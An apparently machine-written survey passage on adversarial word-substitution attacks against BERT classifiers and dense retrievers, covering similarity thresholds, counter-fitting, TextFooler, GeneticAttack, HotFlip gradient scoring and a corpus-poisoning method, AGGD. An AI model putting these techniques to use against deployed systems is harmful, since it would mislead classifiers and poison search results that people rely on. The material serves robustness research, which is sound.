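# Embedding similarity as a limit on how noticeable adversarial substitutions are

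## Why changes to text need a test of perceptibility

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The attacker usually starts with an input that the model, called the victim model, handles correctly and changes it a little at a time until the output is wrong. In text, the attacker often swaps a word for a near-synonym. Most attacks come with the claim that a human reader would not notice the swap, or would at least take the same message from the text. People cannot check every swap an attack tries, so the software computes a similarity score between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the old and new wording, and keeps a swap only if the score is high enough.

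*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020), which introduced the software library of the same name, gives a typical example of an adversarial substitution. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the classifier rated the line as negative with 100% confidence. Few readers would say the two lines differ in meaning, so the classifier seems to be at fault. That conclusion depends on the two words being interchangeable here, which an automated attack checks with a numerical score instead of a human reader.

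### Invisible changes to images

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a photograph's pixel values that would make a network give it a label they chose. They found such changes for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. The image classifier AlexNet labelled a set of altered pictures "ostrich", although each looked just like its original. The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

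*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason to treat a numerical bound as a sign of invisibility. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. If every element of a change η stays below a limit ε of that order (‖η‖∞ < ε), the change is finer than anything the image format records, and a classifier should not respond to it. In the paper's best-known example, the network classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in the 8-bit encoding. When the bound is that small, subtracting the original image from the altered one, pixel by pixel, is enough to establish that a viewer will see no change and have no cause for suspicion, and that the picture still shows a panda.

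Larger bounds are less reliable at keeping changes unnoticeable. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, analysed the responses of 42 people who strengthened a change to a picture until they could just see it. A pixel norm summarises the changes to all the pixel values in a single number. If any pixel norm matched human vision, two changes that alter the same number of pixel values by the same amount should become visible at the same strength. But on a photograph of a cat, people noticed changes around the eyes at a median strength of 37 and changes at random positions only at 62. Norms can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation, although it produces a large pixel distance. Sen and colleagues found that 27 of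 the 32 papers they surveyed used pixel norms in their attacks, and that half of those 27 did so because other papers did.

The pixel bound is therefore also a proxy for perception, but if the bound is small enough, nobody can see the change.

### Every change to text is on the page

Even the smallest edit to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a character, and readers can see the change. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes changes to either characters or words as obvious. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) likewise starts from the observation that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Encoding attacks are the exception. TextAttack's current documentation lists one that inserts invisible characters or swaps letters for lookalike symbols,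 but changes to the wording remain visible.

Attack designers kept the word "imperceptible" but changed its meaning. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) found no consensus on what the word means for language. On one common reading, an imperceptible change preserves the original meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) stays closer to the ordinary sense, that people do not easily notice the change, and adds that researchers enforce this through proxy measures because human checks are inefficient and expensive.

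Text also differs from images in that two similar-looking inputs can have different correct answers. A picture of a panda with a little noise added is still a picture of a panda. But Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) observe in *Elephant in the Room* that adding "not" to a sentence, or replacing "good" with "tolerable", can reverse its sentiment. An attack that ignored this could replace "amazing" with "awful" and count the classifier's switch from positive to negative as a success, although the classifier was right both times.

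### Embeddings, similarity and thresholds

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole sentence. Training gives nearby vectors to items that people use in similar ways. Real word embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "film" has the vector (3, 4) and three other words have the vectors below.

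| Word | Vector | Euclidean distance from "film" | Cosine similarity to "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| cinema | (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| gravel | (4, −3) | 7.07 | 0.00 |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For "film" and "movie" it is √((4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)²) = √2, or about 1.41. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. For the same two words, it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which people interpret as the words being unrelated.

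Distance and cosine can rank a word's neighbours differently. The nearest neighbour of "film" is "movie" by distance but "cinema" by cosine, because the vector for "cinema" points the same way as the one for "film" but is twice as long. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two rankings are the same. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.5 is then equivalent to requiring a distance of at most 1.

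A constraint is a test that a changed input must pass to count as a legitimate adversarial example, and a threshold is the lowest similarity score that the constraint accepts. Morris writes the test as S(x, x_adv) ≥ ε, where x is the original text, x_adv the changed text, S the similarity score and ε the threshold. Here ε is the minimum similarity, whereas in the panda picture it was the maximum change. "Movie" may replace "film" when ε is 0.95, but not when it is 0.97. The geometry doesn't determine which threshold is right, and published attacks have used very different ones. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* reports that the TextFooler attack required a cosine of only 0.5 between the old word and the new, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, while an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, required 0.75, which allows about 41 degrees.

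### The parts of an attack

The TextAttack library builds every attack from four components, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts the same scheme. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, for example whether the classifier now gives any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A transformation proposes changed versions of the text, and the words it may put in a given place are called the candidate set. Constraints reject versions that change the text too much. A search method selects which of the remaining versions to try on the victim model, and in what order.

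TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, shows how these fit together:

1. It deletes each word of the input in turn and records how far the victim model's score moves, which gives a ranking of the words by importance.
2. Starting with the most important word, it draws candidates from the word's neighbours in an embedding space.
3. It discards candidates whose word similarity is too low, candidates that are a different part of speech, and candidates that pull the embedding of the whole sentence too far from the original.
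4. It puts a surviving candidate into the text and moves on to the next word in the ranking, until the label changes or no options remain.

An attack on a model F succeeds when the altered text x_adv meets the goal G(F, x_adv) and satisfies every constraint C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv), where x is the original text. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs for which the attack finds an allowed change that causes an error. Loosening a constraint's threshold allows more candidates, so this rate can rise even when the victim model and the search stay the same. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing published attacks directly for this reason. Of the 24 attacks it lists, 11 include a constraint on the similarity or distance between embeddings.

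### Four kinds of constraint

What an attacker has to preserve depends on who will see the result. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished between a change that people can't detect, a change that preserves the content however visible it is, and an input that looks genuine to a person. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright detector, but his viewers want to see the match and will put up with strange cropping as long as they can follow it. His changes have to preserve the content, but they can be visible.

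Morris and colleagues adapted this scheme to language. They name four kinds of constraint and illustrate a violation of each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

Semantics constraints require a change to preserve the meaning of the text. Changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" violates them, even though the new line is good English and only one word differs. Grammaticality constraints rule out "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the meaning but gets the verb wrong. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker would need the grammaticality constraint, because the paper still has to read as competent writing.

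Overlap constraints limit how far the two texts differ character by character, for example by capping the number of single-character edits. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" exceeds any sensible limit. Such limits suit attacks that misspell words. Non-suspicion constraints require that the text appear unmodified, and "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" fails because "gonna" has no recorded use before 1806. Non-suspicion depends on context, since a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

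Embedding similarity addresses the first kind, semantics. Grammar checkers and edit counts can handle the next two. Synonym substitution attacks are also meant to achieve non-suspicion, but the 24 documented attacks include little that tests for it. The closest is a check, used in three of them, of how probable the new wording is under a language model.

### Four claims inside one word

"Imperceptible" can therefore stand for several claims about people, which need different tests. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked their participants separate questions, and four of the measures matter most here.

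| Claim | What people see | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preservation | Original and changed text | Whether the two say the same thing |
| Validity | Changed text alone | Which label it deserves, for comparison with the original's label |
| Suspiciousness | Changed text alone | Whether a human wrote it or a computer altered it |
| Detectability | Changed text alone | Which of the words are the altered ones |

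An attacker wants the first two to be high and the last two to be low. The word "valid" can mislead in this literature, because Morris and others also use it for any change that passes an attack's constraints, whatever label people would give the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested detectability in two ways. They first let people mark as many words as they liked, but only if those people had already called the text computer-altered. Later they told everyone how many words to find. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on attacks against language models that review scientific papers, also separates suspecting a text from locating the change. Its evaluators first tried to tell which papers had been attacked and then, knowing that a paper had been attacked, looked for the altered paragraph.

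A substitution can preserve a text's true label, preserve its meaning or avoid suspicion without doing all three. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" in a film review to "Gargantuan character interaction", and the classifier's prediction went from positive to negative. A reader would probably still take the new line as praise, so the substitution is plausibly valid, but it invites suspicion because hardly anyone writes that way. "Poor character interaction" would arouse no suspicion, but it reverses the label. "Decent character interaction" might keep the positive label but noticeably weaken the praise, so it would fail only to preserve meaning.

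A substitution can preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine replacing "why" with "wherefore" in a task where a model classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. A reader can also suspect a change without being able to locate it, most easily when two words clash. Their collection of attack outputs includes the phrase "they does", and a reader who sees only that phrase knows something is wrong but not which word is new.

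A similarity score compares two texts, but meaning preservation is the only one of the four claims that rests on such a comparison. Validity depends on the task, which a general-purpose similarity score does not take into account. The other two depend on how the changed text reads to someone who has never seen the original. A high score is not reliable indirect evidence for all four claims either, because embeddings can be close without the wording being interchangeable. Closeness reflects similar use, and people use "summer" and "winter" in much the same sentences.

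Researchers still filter attacks by similarity despite doubts about the practice. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses large language models to write its attacks and keeps a similarity threshold, even though it acknowledges that cosine similarity does not effectively reflect the quality of the results. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) reports that research on adversarial text from the perspective of human perception is still limited. This leaves open which of the four claims, if any, a similarity score supports.

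## Drawing candidate words from an embedding space

GeneticAttack and TextFooler take their candidates from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. This only works if the neighbours are synonyms, and in ordinary word embeddings some of the closest neighbours are antonyms. Both attacks therefore use vectors adjusted to bring listed synonyms closer together and move listed antonyms further apart.

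### Why opposites end up as neighbours

Many methods for training word vectors rely on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. These methods learn only from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. This makes "expensive" and "inexpensive" hard to tell apart, because people write about expensive and inexpensive hotels in nearly the same sentences.

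*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors. The five nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". Those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

Mrkšić and colleagues were trying to improve dialogue systems, not develop attacks. The same confusion causes errors in dialogue systems too, because a restaurant finder that treats "cheap" and "expensive" as synonyms will send people to the wrong restaurants.

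### Counter-fitting

The proposed remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts word vectors that have already been trained. It defines the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine, so d is 0 when their vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It then moves the vectors to minimise a loss function with three terms.

The antonym term adds max(0, δ − d) to the loss for every listed pair of antonyms, with δ = 1. If two antonyms start with a cosine of 0.8, then d = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the pair adds 0.8 to the loss. Moving the vectors apart reduces this amount, which reaches zero when they are at right angles. The term therefore pushes antonyms to be unrelated, with a cosine of 0, but does not push them to point in opposite directions.

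The synonym term adds max(0, d − γ) for every listed pair of synonyms, where d is the cosine distance between their vectors and γ = 0. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 adds 0.2, and a pair adds nothing only when its vectors point in the same direction.

These two terms alone could move a word away from good neighbours that appear on no list. The third term, vector space preservation, discourages this by adding a penalty of max(0, new distance − old distance) for each neighbour that lay within a radius ρ = 0.2 of the word in the original space. A neighbour that moves from 0.1 to 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.2, while one that moves closer adds none. The term treats good and bad neighbours alike, so it also holds together unlisted opposites that started out close.

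Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three terms equally and ran the optimisation for 20 passes, which took under two minutes on a laptop. They took 31,828 synonym pairs from the Paraphrase Database, a large collection of words and phrases with related meanings. They took 12,802 antonym pairs from that database and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by hand. The antonym pairs could include at most 25,604 of the 76,427 words in the vocabulary, so at least 66% of the words had no listed antonym.

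| Word | Nearest neighbours in GloVe | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The opposites are gone, but some of the remaining words are not synonyms. "Afford" is a verb, so it cannot replace the adjective "expensive", and "a BBC passport" does not mean "a British passport".

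Counter-fitting also improved results on a broader test, SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, with instructions to ignore mere association. The rank correlation between GloVe similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For Paragram-SL999, vectors that other researchers had trained on paraphrases, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74, which is close to the average correlation of 0.78 between an individual annotator's ranking and the collective one. Most of the benefit came from antonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone raised Paragram's correlation to 0.74, whereas the Paraphrase Database's synonyms alone left it at 0.68.

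Mrkšić and colleagues also looked at 17 pairs that the Paragram vectors had ranked far too high or too low. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, and five of those eight were on neither list, so the adjustments do extend beyond the listed pairs. It did not correct others, including "groom" and "bride", and "dinner" and "breakfast".

Papers on attacks often call these vectors "counter-fitted GloVe". In TextAttack, the function with that name loads files labelled Paragram, so an attack run through the library may search a different space from the one its paper describes.

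### The candidate stage of GeneticAttack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, introduced GeneticAttack and used counter-fitted GloVe vectors for it. They expected that swapping words for their neighbours without regard to syntax would produce sentences that look odd, so they added a language model as a second filter. One round of substitution goes as follows:

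1. Pick a word from the text at random, favouring words that have many neighbours within a distance δ, and leaving out common articles and prepositions.
2. Find the word's N = 8 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance and discard any that are further away than δ = 0.5.
3. Score how well each remaining candidate fits the surrounding words, using a language model trained on a billion words of text, and keep the K = 4 best.
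4. Try those on the victim model and keep the one that gives the attacker's chosen label the highest probability.

The candidate list contains at most N neighbours of the original word, all within distance δ. A common adjective may have dozens of neighbours within δ, so N determines where its list stops. A word in a sparser part of the space may have only two, and without δ its list would also include more distant words, which could have almost any meaning.

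The language model filter only ranks candidates, so if the distance limit leaves four or fewer, all of them pass, however badly they fit. In one published example, a negative film review, the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific", "kids" to "youngsters", and "considered slightly funny" to "regarded slightly funny". "Regarded" is close to "considered" in meaning, but it needs "as" after it. The classifier went from 78.0% confidence in "negative" to 59.8% in "positive".

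The full attack keeps a population of 60 altered texts, combines pairs of them at random and applies the steps above to the results, for up to 20 generations. Alzantot and colleagues allowed it to change at most 20% of the words in a film review. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy version that applied the same four steps without a population. Both versions used the same embedding space with the same limits, so the difference came from the search.

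### The candidate stage of TextFooler

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), starts from a longer list. For each word it tries to replace, it takes up to N = 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, all with a cosine similarity above δ = 0.7. Part-of-speech and whole-sentence checks then remove some of these candidates.

If any of the remaining candidates change the victim model's predicted label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it inserts the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

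Similarity therefore guides only the choice of the last substitution. Against BERT on a set of news articles averaging 43 words, TextFooler changed 22% of the words, or roughly nine per article. In a successful attack of that length, it would have chosen the first eight replacements by how much they lowered BERT's confidence in the correct label. For those eight, it did not prefer a perfect synonym to a candidate that barely met the similarity thresholds, so only the thresholds limited how far the meaning could shift.

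The TextFooler paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's version of the attack uses 0.5. According to a comment in its source code, an analysis of the released code and some empirical results point to the lower value. TextAttack also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, an exception that the paper's part-of-speech rule does not include.

The lower value widens the permitted angle between the two words from about 46 degrees to 60. Jin and colleagues warn that a lower δ produces more varied but less similar candidates, and they present δ = 0.7 with N = 50 as the setting that balances variety and similarity. If TextAttack's analysis is right, anyone who ran the released code got looser substitutions than the paper describes. The analysis does not prove which value produced the published results, though the value in the code is more likely.

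### Converting one threshold into another

GeneticAttack's limit of 0.5 looks looser than TextFooler's 0.7. It is actually stricter, because the first number is a maximum distance and the second a minimum cosine. Counter-fitted vectors usually have length 1, so the formula for vectors of that length converts one into the other:

d² = 2(1 − cosine)

| Minimum cosine | Largest angle | Maximum distance d | Maximum d² |
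|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 41° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.875 | 29° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.20 | 0.04 |

All three papers have a setting called δ, but they define it differently. For Mrkšić and colleagues it is a value of 1 − cosine, for Alzantot and colleagues a Euclidean distance, and for Jin and colleagues a cosine. A δ of 1.0 would mean an angle of 90 degrees between word vectors in the first paper, 60 degrees in the second and 0 degrees in the third.

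GeneticAttack's own limit has been described in three ways. Read literally, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.875. TextAttack's version of the attack also labels the limit as a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but its code adds up the squared differences without taking the square root. The limit therefore applies to d², and the minimum cosine is 0.75, which matches the value Morris and colleagues report for GeneticAttack. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same attack with a minimum similarity of 0.5. Depending on which description a researcher follows, the attack may replace a word with another up to 29, 41 or 60 degrees away.

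Even after conversion to the same measure, two thresholds are comparable only if they apply to the same vectors. Counter-fitting changes the cosine between "east" and "west", for example, so a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows different substitutions in GloVe than in the counter-fitted space. A threshold for words also cannot be compared with one for whole sentences.

How far a substitute can be from the original word also depends on which word the attack measures from. An improved version of GeneticAttack, published in 2019, may replace the same word several times. TextAttack's implementation compares each new word with the one it replaces, not with the word in the original text. With a limit of about 41 degrees per step, two steps in the same direction can reach a word about 83 degrees from the original, with a cosine of 0.125. TextAttack's implementation of the first GeneticAttack avoids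 this by never changing a word twice.

### Candidates that come with no distance limit

Other attacks do not search for neighbours in an embedding space. PWWS takes a word's synonyms from WordNet, which groups words by meaning. PSO uses HowNet, which describes each word through small units of meaning. These resources only list words, so an attacker has no distance limit to tighten. A listed synonym may also belong to a different sense of the original word.

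BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE get their candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words from the surrounding text. They take the most probable words at a given position. This tends to produce fluent text, but a probable word may not be similar in meaning to the original. For example, "superb" and "dreadful" both fit well in "the acting was ___". The 50 most probable words can include many opposites, and a masked language model has no antonym list to remove them.

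The limit on how much the meaning changes therefore has to come from another part of the attack, usually a similarity score for the sentence. Zhan and colleagues list minimum scores of 0.8 for BAE, 0.7 for CLARE and only 0.2 for BERT-Attack. An attacker can also add a word-level limit, but in TextAttack a candidate with no vector in the chosen embedding passes it by default.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) illustrates how the sources differ with attacks on a line from a film review that lists passion, melodrama, sorrow, laughter and tears. BAE changed "sorrow" to "humor" and "tears" to "greed". A2T, which used counter-fitted vectors here, changed the same two words to "bereavement" and "sobs". A2T's version is stilted but keeps roughly the original meaning, while BAE's reads easily but changes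 the meaning. The source of candidates can be chosen separately from the rest of the attack, and TextAttack offers A2T with either source.

Zhan and colleagues compared the sources more systematically, with BERT as the victim model and the number of candidates held equal. Masked language models and counter-fitted vectors gave clearly higher success rates than WordNet or HowNet, but needed more queries to the victim model. Counter-fitted vectors and WordNet raised perplexity much more than the others did. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here GPT-2, so the larger increase suggests odder wording. But counter-fitted vectors kept sentence similarity higher than most of the masked language models did.

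### How many candidates to allow

Jin and colleagues expected a longer candidate list to cost similarity, since the extra words come from further away. Zhan and colleagues tested list lengths from 10 to 80 and found something different. On news articles, they reported these changes when they went from 10 candidates to 50 and left the rest of the attack alone:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Queries to the victim model | +121% |
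| Attack success rate | +19% |
| Number of words changed | −15% |
| Added grammatical errors | −5.3% |
| Increase in perplexity | −1.1% |
| Sentence similarity | +0.94% |

With more candidates, the attack succeeded more often and its output scored slightly better on every automatic measure. This is probably because a longer list is more likely to contain a highly damaging word, so the attack needs fewer substitutions. Sentence similarity can then rise even though some of the substitutes are further from the original words. The main drawback was the number of queries, which grew much faster than any of the benefits. With WordNet and HowNet, the length of the list hardly mattered, probably because those resources offer few substitutes.

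These results do not show whether readers would notice the substitutions less, because none of the measures that Zhan and colleagues call "imperceptibility" involves a reader. One strange word among forty may stand out more than two ordinary ones, but it scores better on a count of changed words.

The number of candidates is one part of what Zhan and colleagues call the search space, along with their source and the constraints on them. They built one search space to make changes less perceptible, with 20 candidates from HowNet and a strict sentence-similarity limit. They built another to make attacks succeed, with 20 candidates from the masked language model RoBERTa and no similarity limits. TextFooler's search method succeeded on 8% of news articles in the first search space, 85% in the second, and 51% in its original one.

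The search space for less perceptible changes has no word-level similarity limit. When the researchers tested such a limit, it lowered the success rate, as expected, but also consistently increased the number of grammatical errors, so they relied on the sentence score alone. This choice is reasonable given their measures, but it means that only an automatic sentence comparison checks whether the meaning is preserved.

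### Static vectors in a 2026 attack

Static word vectors, which give a word the same position whatever sentence it appears in, remain in use alongside masked language models. GAversary, the attack that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the counter-fitted vectors that come with TextAttack. It is a genetic algorithm like GeneticAttack but finds neighbours differently. It removes the word to be replaced, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words whose vectors are closest to that estimate. It then keeps the candidate that moves the victim model furthest towards an error.

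Searching around the gap borrows from masked language models, but it protects less against noticeable substitutions than a neighbour search does, because distance is no longer measured from the original word. GAversary also has no part-of-speech test or similarity threshold.

GAversary was the most damaging of the three attacks that Singh and colleagues compared. On film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84% to 20%, while BAE reduced it to 36% and A2T to 60%. It also changed more of the words: 21%, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T. Zhan and colleagues' point about search spaces applies here, because BAE and A2T had to satisfy similarity constraints and GAversary did not. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the genetic search from that of the missing constraints.

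Many of GAversary's substitutions look sensible, such as "nebulous" for "unclear" and "mister" for "mr", but it also replaced "the" with "per" several times, even though its rules exclude such common words. Singh and colleagues also found that all three attacks replaced names and abbreviations. "Melbourne" became other Australian cities, A2T changed the day of a US Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday, and GAversary changed "Congress" to "Senate" in a headline about the same vote. They attribute these changes to relying on embedding similarity alone, since names of the same kind appear in similar contexts. Antonym lists are little help here, because names like "Melbourne" have no antonyms. Singh and colleagues suggest detecting names before the attack begins and leaving them unchanged.

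## Choosing substitutions by gradient, and why this favours distant tokens

GeneticAttack and TextFooler test each substitute by putting it into the text and running the victim model on the result. They need no access to the model's internals, but every candidate requires a query. An attacker who has the model's parameters (a white-box attacker) can instead use a single gradient to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary, so the attack no longer has to start from a list of neighbours. But the estimate does not limit how far the new word can be from the old one, and distant words tend to get the highest scores.

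### The HotFlip score

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate that many later attacks use, designed for swapping characters and then adapted to words. It starts from the victim model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker wants to increase this loss. The model first turns each word into its embedding, so the loss depends on the vector at each position. The gradient g at a position has one entry for each number in that vector, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

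For a small change to the vector, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of that change with g (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Replacing word w with word v changes the vector from e_w to e_v, so:

estimated change in loss = (e_v − e_w) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the score in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the item present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing w with v changes w's entry from 1 to 0 and v's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the loss's derivative with respect to v's entry minus its derivative with respect to w's. By the chain rule, these derivatives are e_v · g and e_w · g, which gives the same formula.

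The two-number vectors used earlier for "film" (3, 4) and its possible substitutes show the arithmetic. Suppose the gradient at the position of "film" is g = (0.1, −0.2).

| Substitute | Change in the vector | Distance from "film" | Cosine between the change and g | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movie | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| cinema | (3, 4) | 5.00 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| gravel | (1, −7) | 7.07 | 0.95 | 1.5 |

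An attacker who simply took the highest score would replace "film" with "gravel".

The estimate is popular because it takes only one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Testing every possible swap in a 20-word sentence with a 10,000-word vocabulary would take about 200,000 forward passes.

To make several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each step. It recomputes the gradient for each of them, because a gradient describes the loss only near the text used to compute it. The number of passes through the model therefore grows with b times the number of changes, but not with vocabulary size.

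### Distance multiplies the score

Rearranging the formula for cosine similarity gives another form of the HotFlip score:

(e_v − e_w) · g = ‖e_v − e_w‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here ‖e_v − e_w‖ is the distance between the two word vectors, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the move from w to v. A similarity constraint uses a different angle, the one between the two word vectors.

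At any one position, the gradient norm ‖g‖ is the same for every candidate, so only distance and direction affect the ranking. "Movie" and "gravel" both have a cosine of 0.95 with the gradient, but "gravel" is five times as far away, so it scores five times as much. Distance can also make up for a worse direction. A word at distance 2 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.6 × ‖g‖, while a word at distance 0.5 with a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.45 × ‖g‖. "Cinema" scores badly despite its distance because the move to it points away from the gradient.

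The attacker can rank candidates at a position by e_v · g alone, because the formula subtracts the same e_w · g from every candidate's score. Once the attacker has computed g, the old word's vector no longer affects the ranking, so being a synonym of the old word doesn't in itself raise a candidate's rank.

### Where the estimate fails

The score assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate however far the vector moves. Real loss functions curve, so the score's error grows with distance. For example, suppose that an embedding is a single number u, that the current word is at u = 0, and that replacing it with a word at u changes the loss by u − 0.6u². The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated gain for a token at u is u.

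| Position of the token | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.176 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 |

The estimate ranks the token at 2 first, although choosing it would lower the loss and help the model. The error is 0.6u², so a token ten times farther away has an error a hundred times larger, 2.4 instead of 0.024.

A distance limit of 1 removes the token at 2 and leaves the one at 0.2, which does raise the loss. So a limit meant to preserve meaning can also restrict the search to tokens whose estimated gains are more reliable. But it can also remove effective substitutions, such as a token at 1.2, whose true gain of 0.336 would be almost twice that of the token at 0.2.

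This benefit depends on measuring distance in the space where the gradient is taken. That is the victim model's own embedding space, but a constraint may use counter-fitted vectors, and two words can be close in one space and far apart in the other. A cosine limit also doesn't necessarily limit distance, as the example of "film" and "cinema" showed.

An attacker can also use the ranking as a shortlist and run the victim model on the top few candidates. That check would rule out the token at 2, since the loss would fall. But it tests only the loss, so "gravel" would pass if it really did make a classifier misjudge a film review, and only a separate constraint could reject it.

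### How often the top-ranked token is the best one

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of substitutes with their true ranking. The gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time.

These figures come from attacks on dense retrievers, search systems that represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages that best match a query. In corpus poisoning, the attacker plants a passage that the retriever will return for as many queries as possible, on any topic. The attacker starts with an ordinary passage and keeps swapping tokens to increase its average similarity to a set of training queries. The passage doesn't have to keep its meaning, so the attack can replace a token with any other in the vocabulary, however dissimilar the two are.

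A 9% success rate is too low for an attacker to rely on the gradient's first choice, but it is far better than guessing. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,500, the figure Su and colleagues use to illustrate the size of the search, would be the best one about 0.003% of the time. They also found that 30 candidates chosen by gradient worked as well as 900 chosen at random. The gradient is therefore much better for producing a shortlist than for making the final choice.

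HotFlip, as attackers use it against retrievers, picks one position at random and tests the top candidates there, for example the top 150. Su and colleagues proposed Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD), which tests the same number of candidates but takes the top five at each of 30 positions. They compared the candidate sets from AGGD, HotFlip and random sampling on one retriever, Contriever. The best candidate across the three sets appeared in AGGD's set more than 85% of the time and in HotFlip's less than 13% of the time. Good substitutions cluster near the top of each position's ranking, so testing lower-ranked candidates at one position adds little.

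How much this helps depends on the victim. The table gives the share of test queries for which a single planted passage appeared among the top 20 results from a pool of 10,000 passages. The queries came from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches.

| Retriever | Random candidates | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
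| DPR trained on Natural Questions | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The gradient makes a large difference only against ANCE. Contriever is so easy to attack that random candidates are enough for most of the attack's success, and DPR resists all three methods.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting passages are often incoherent, which makes them easy to detect and filter out. They measured accuracy only for attacks without a similarity limit. A first-order estimate should work better over short distances, so their accuracy figures may be too low for an attack with a strict limit.

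### Distant words really do more damage

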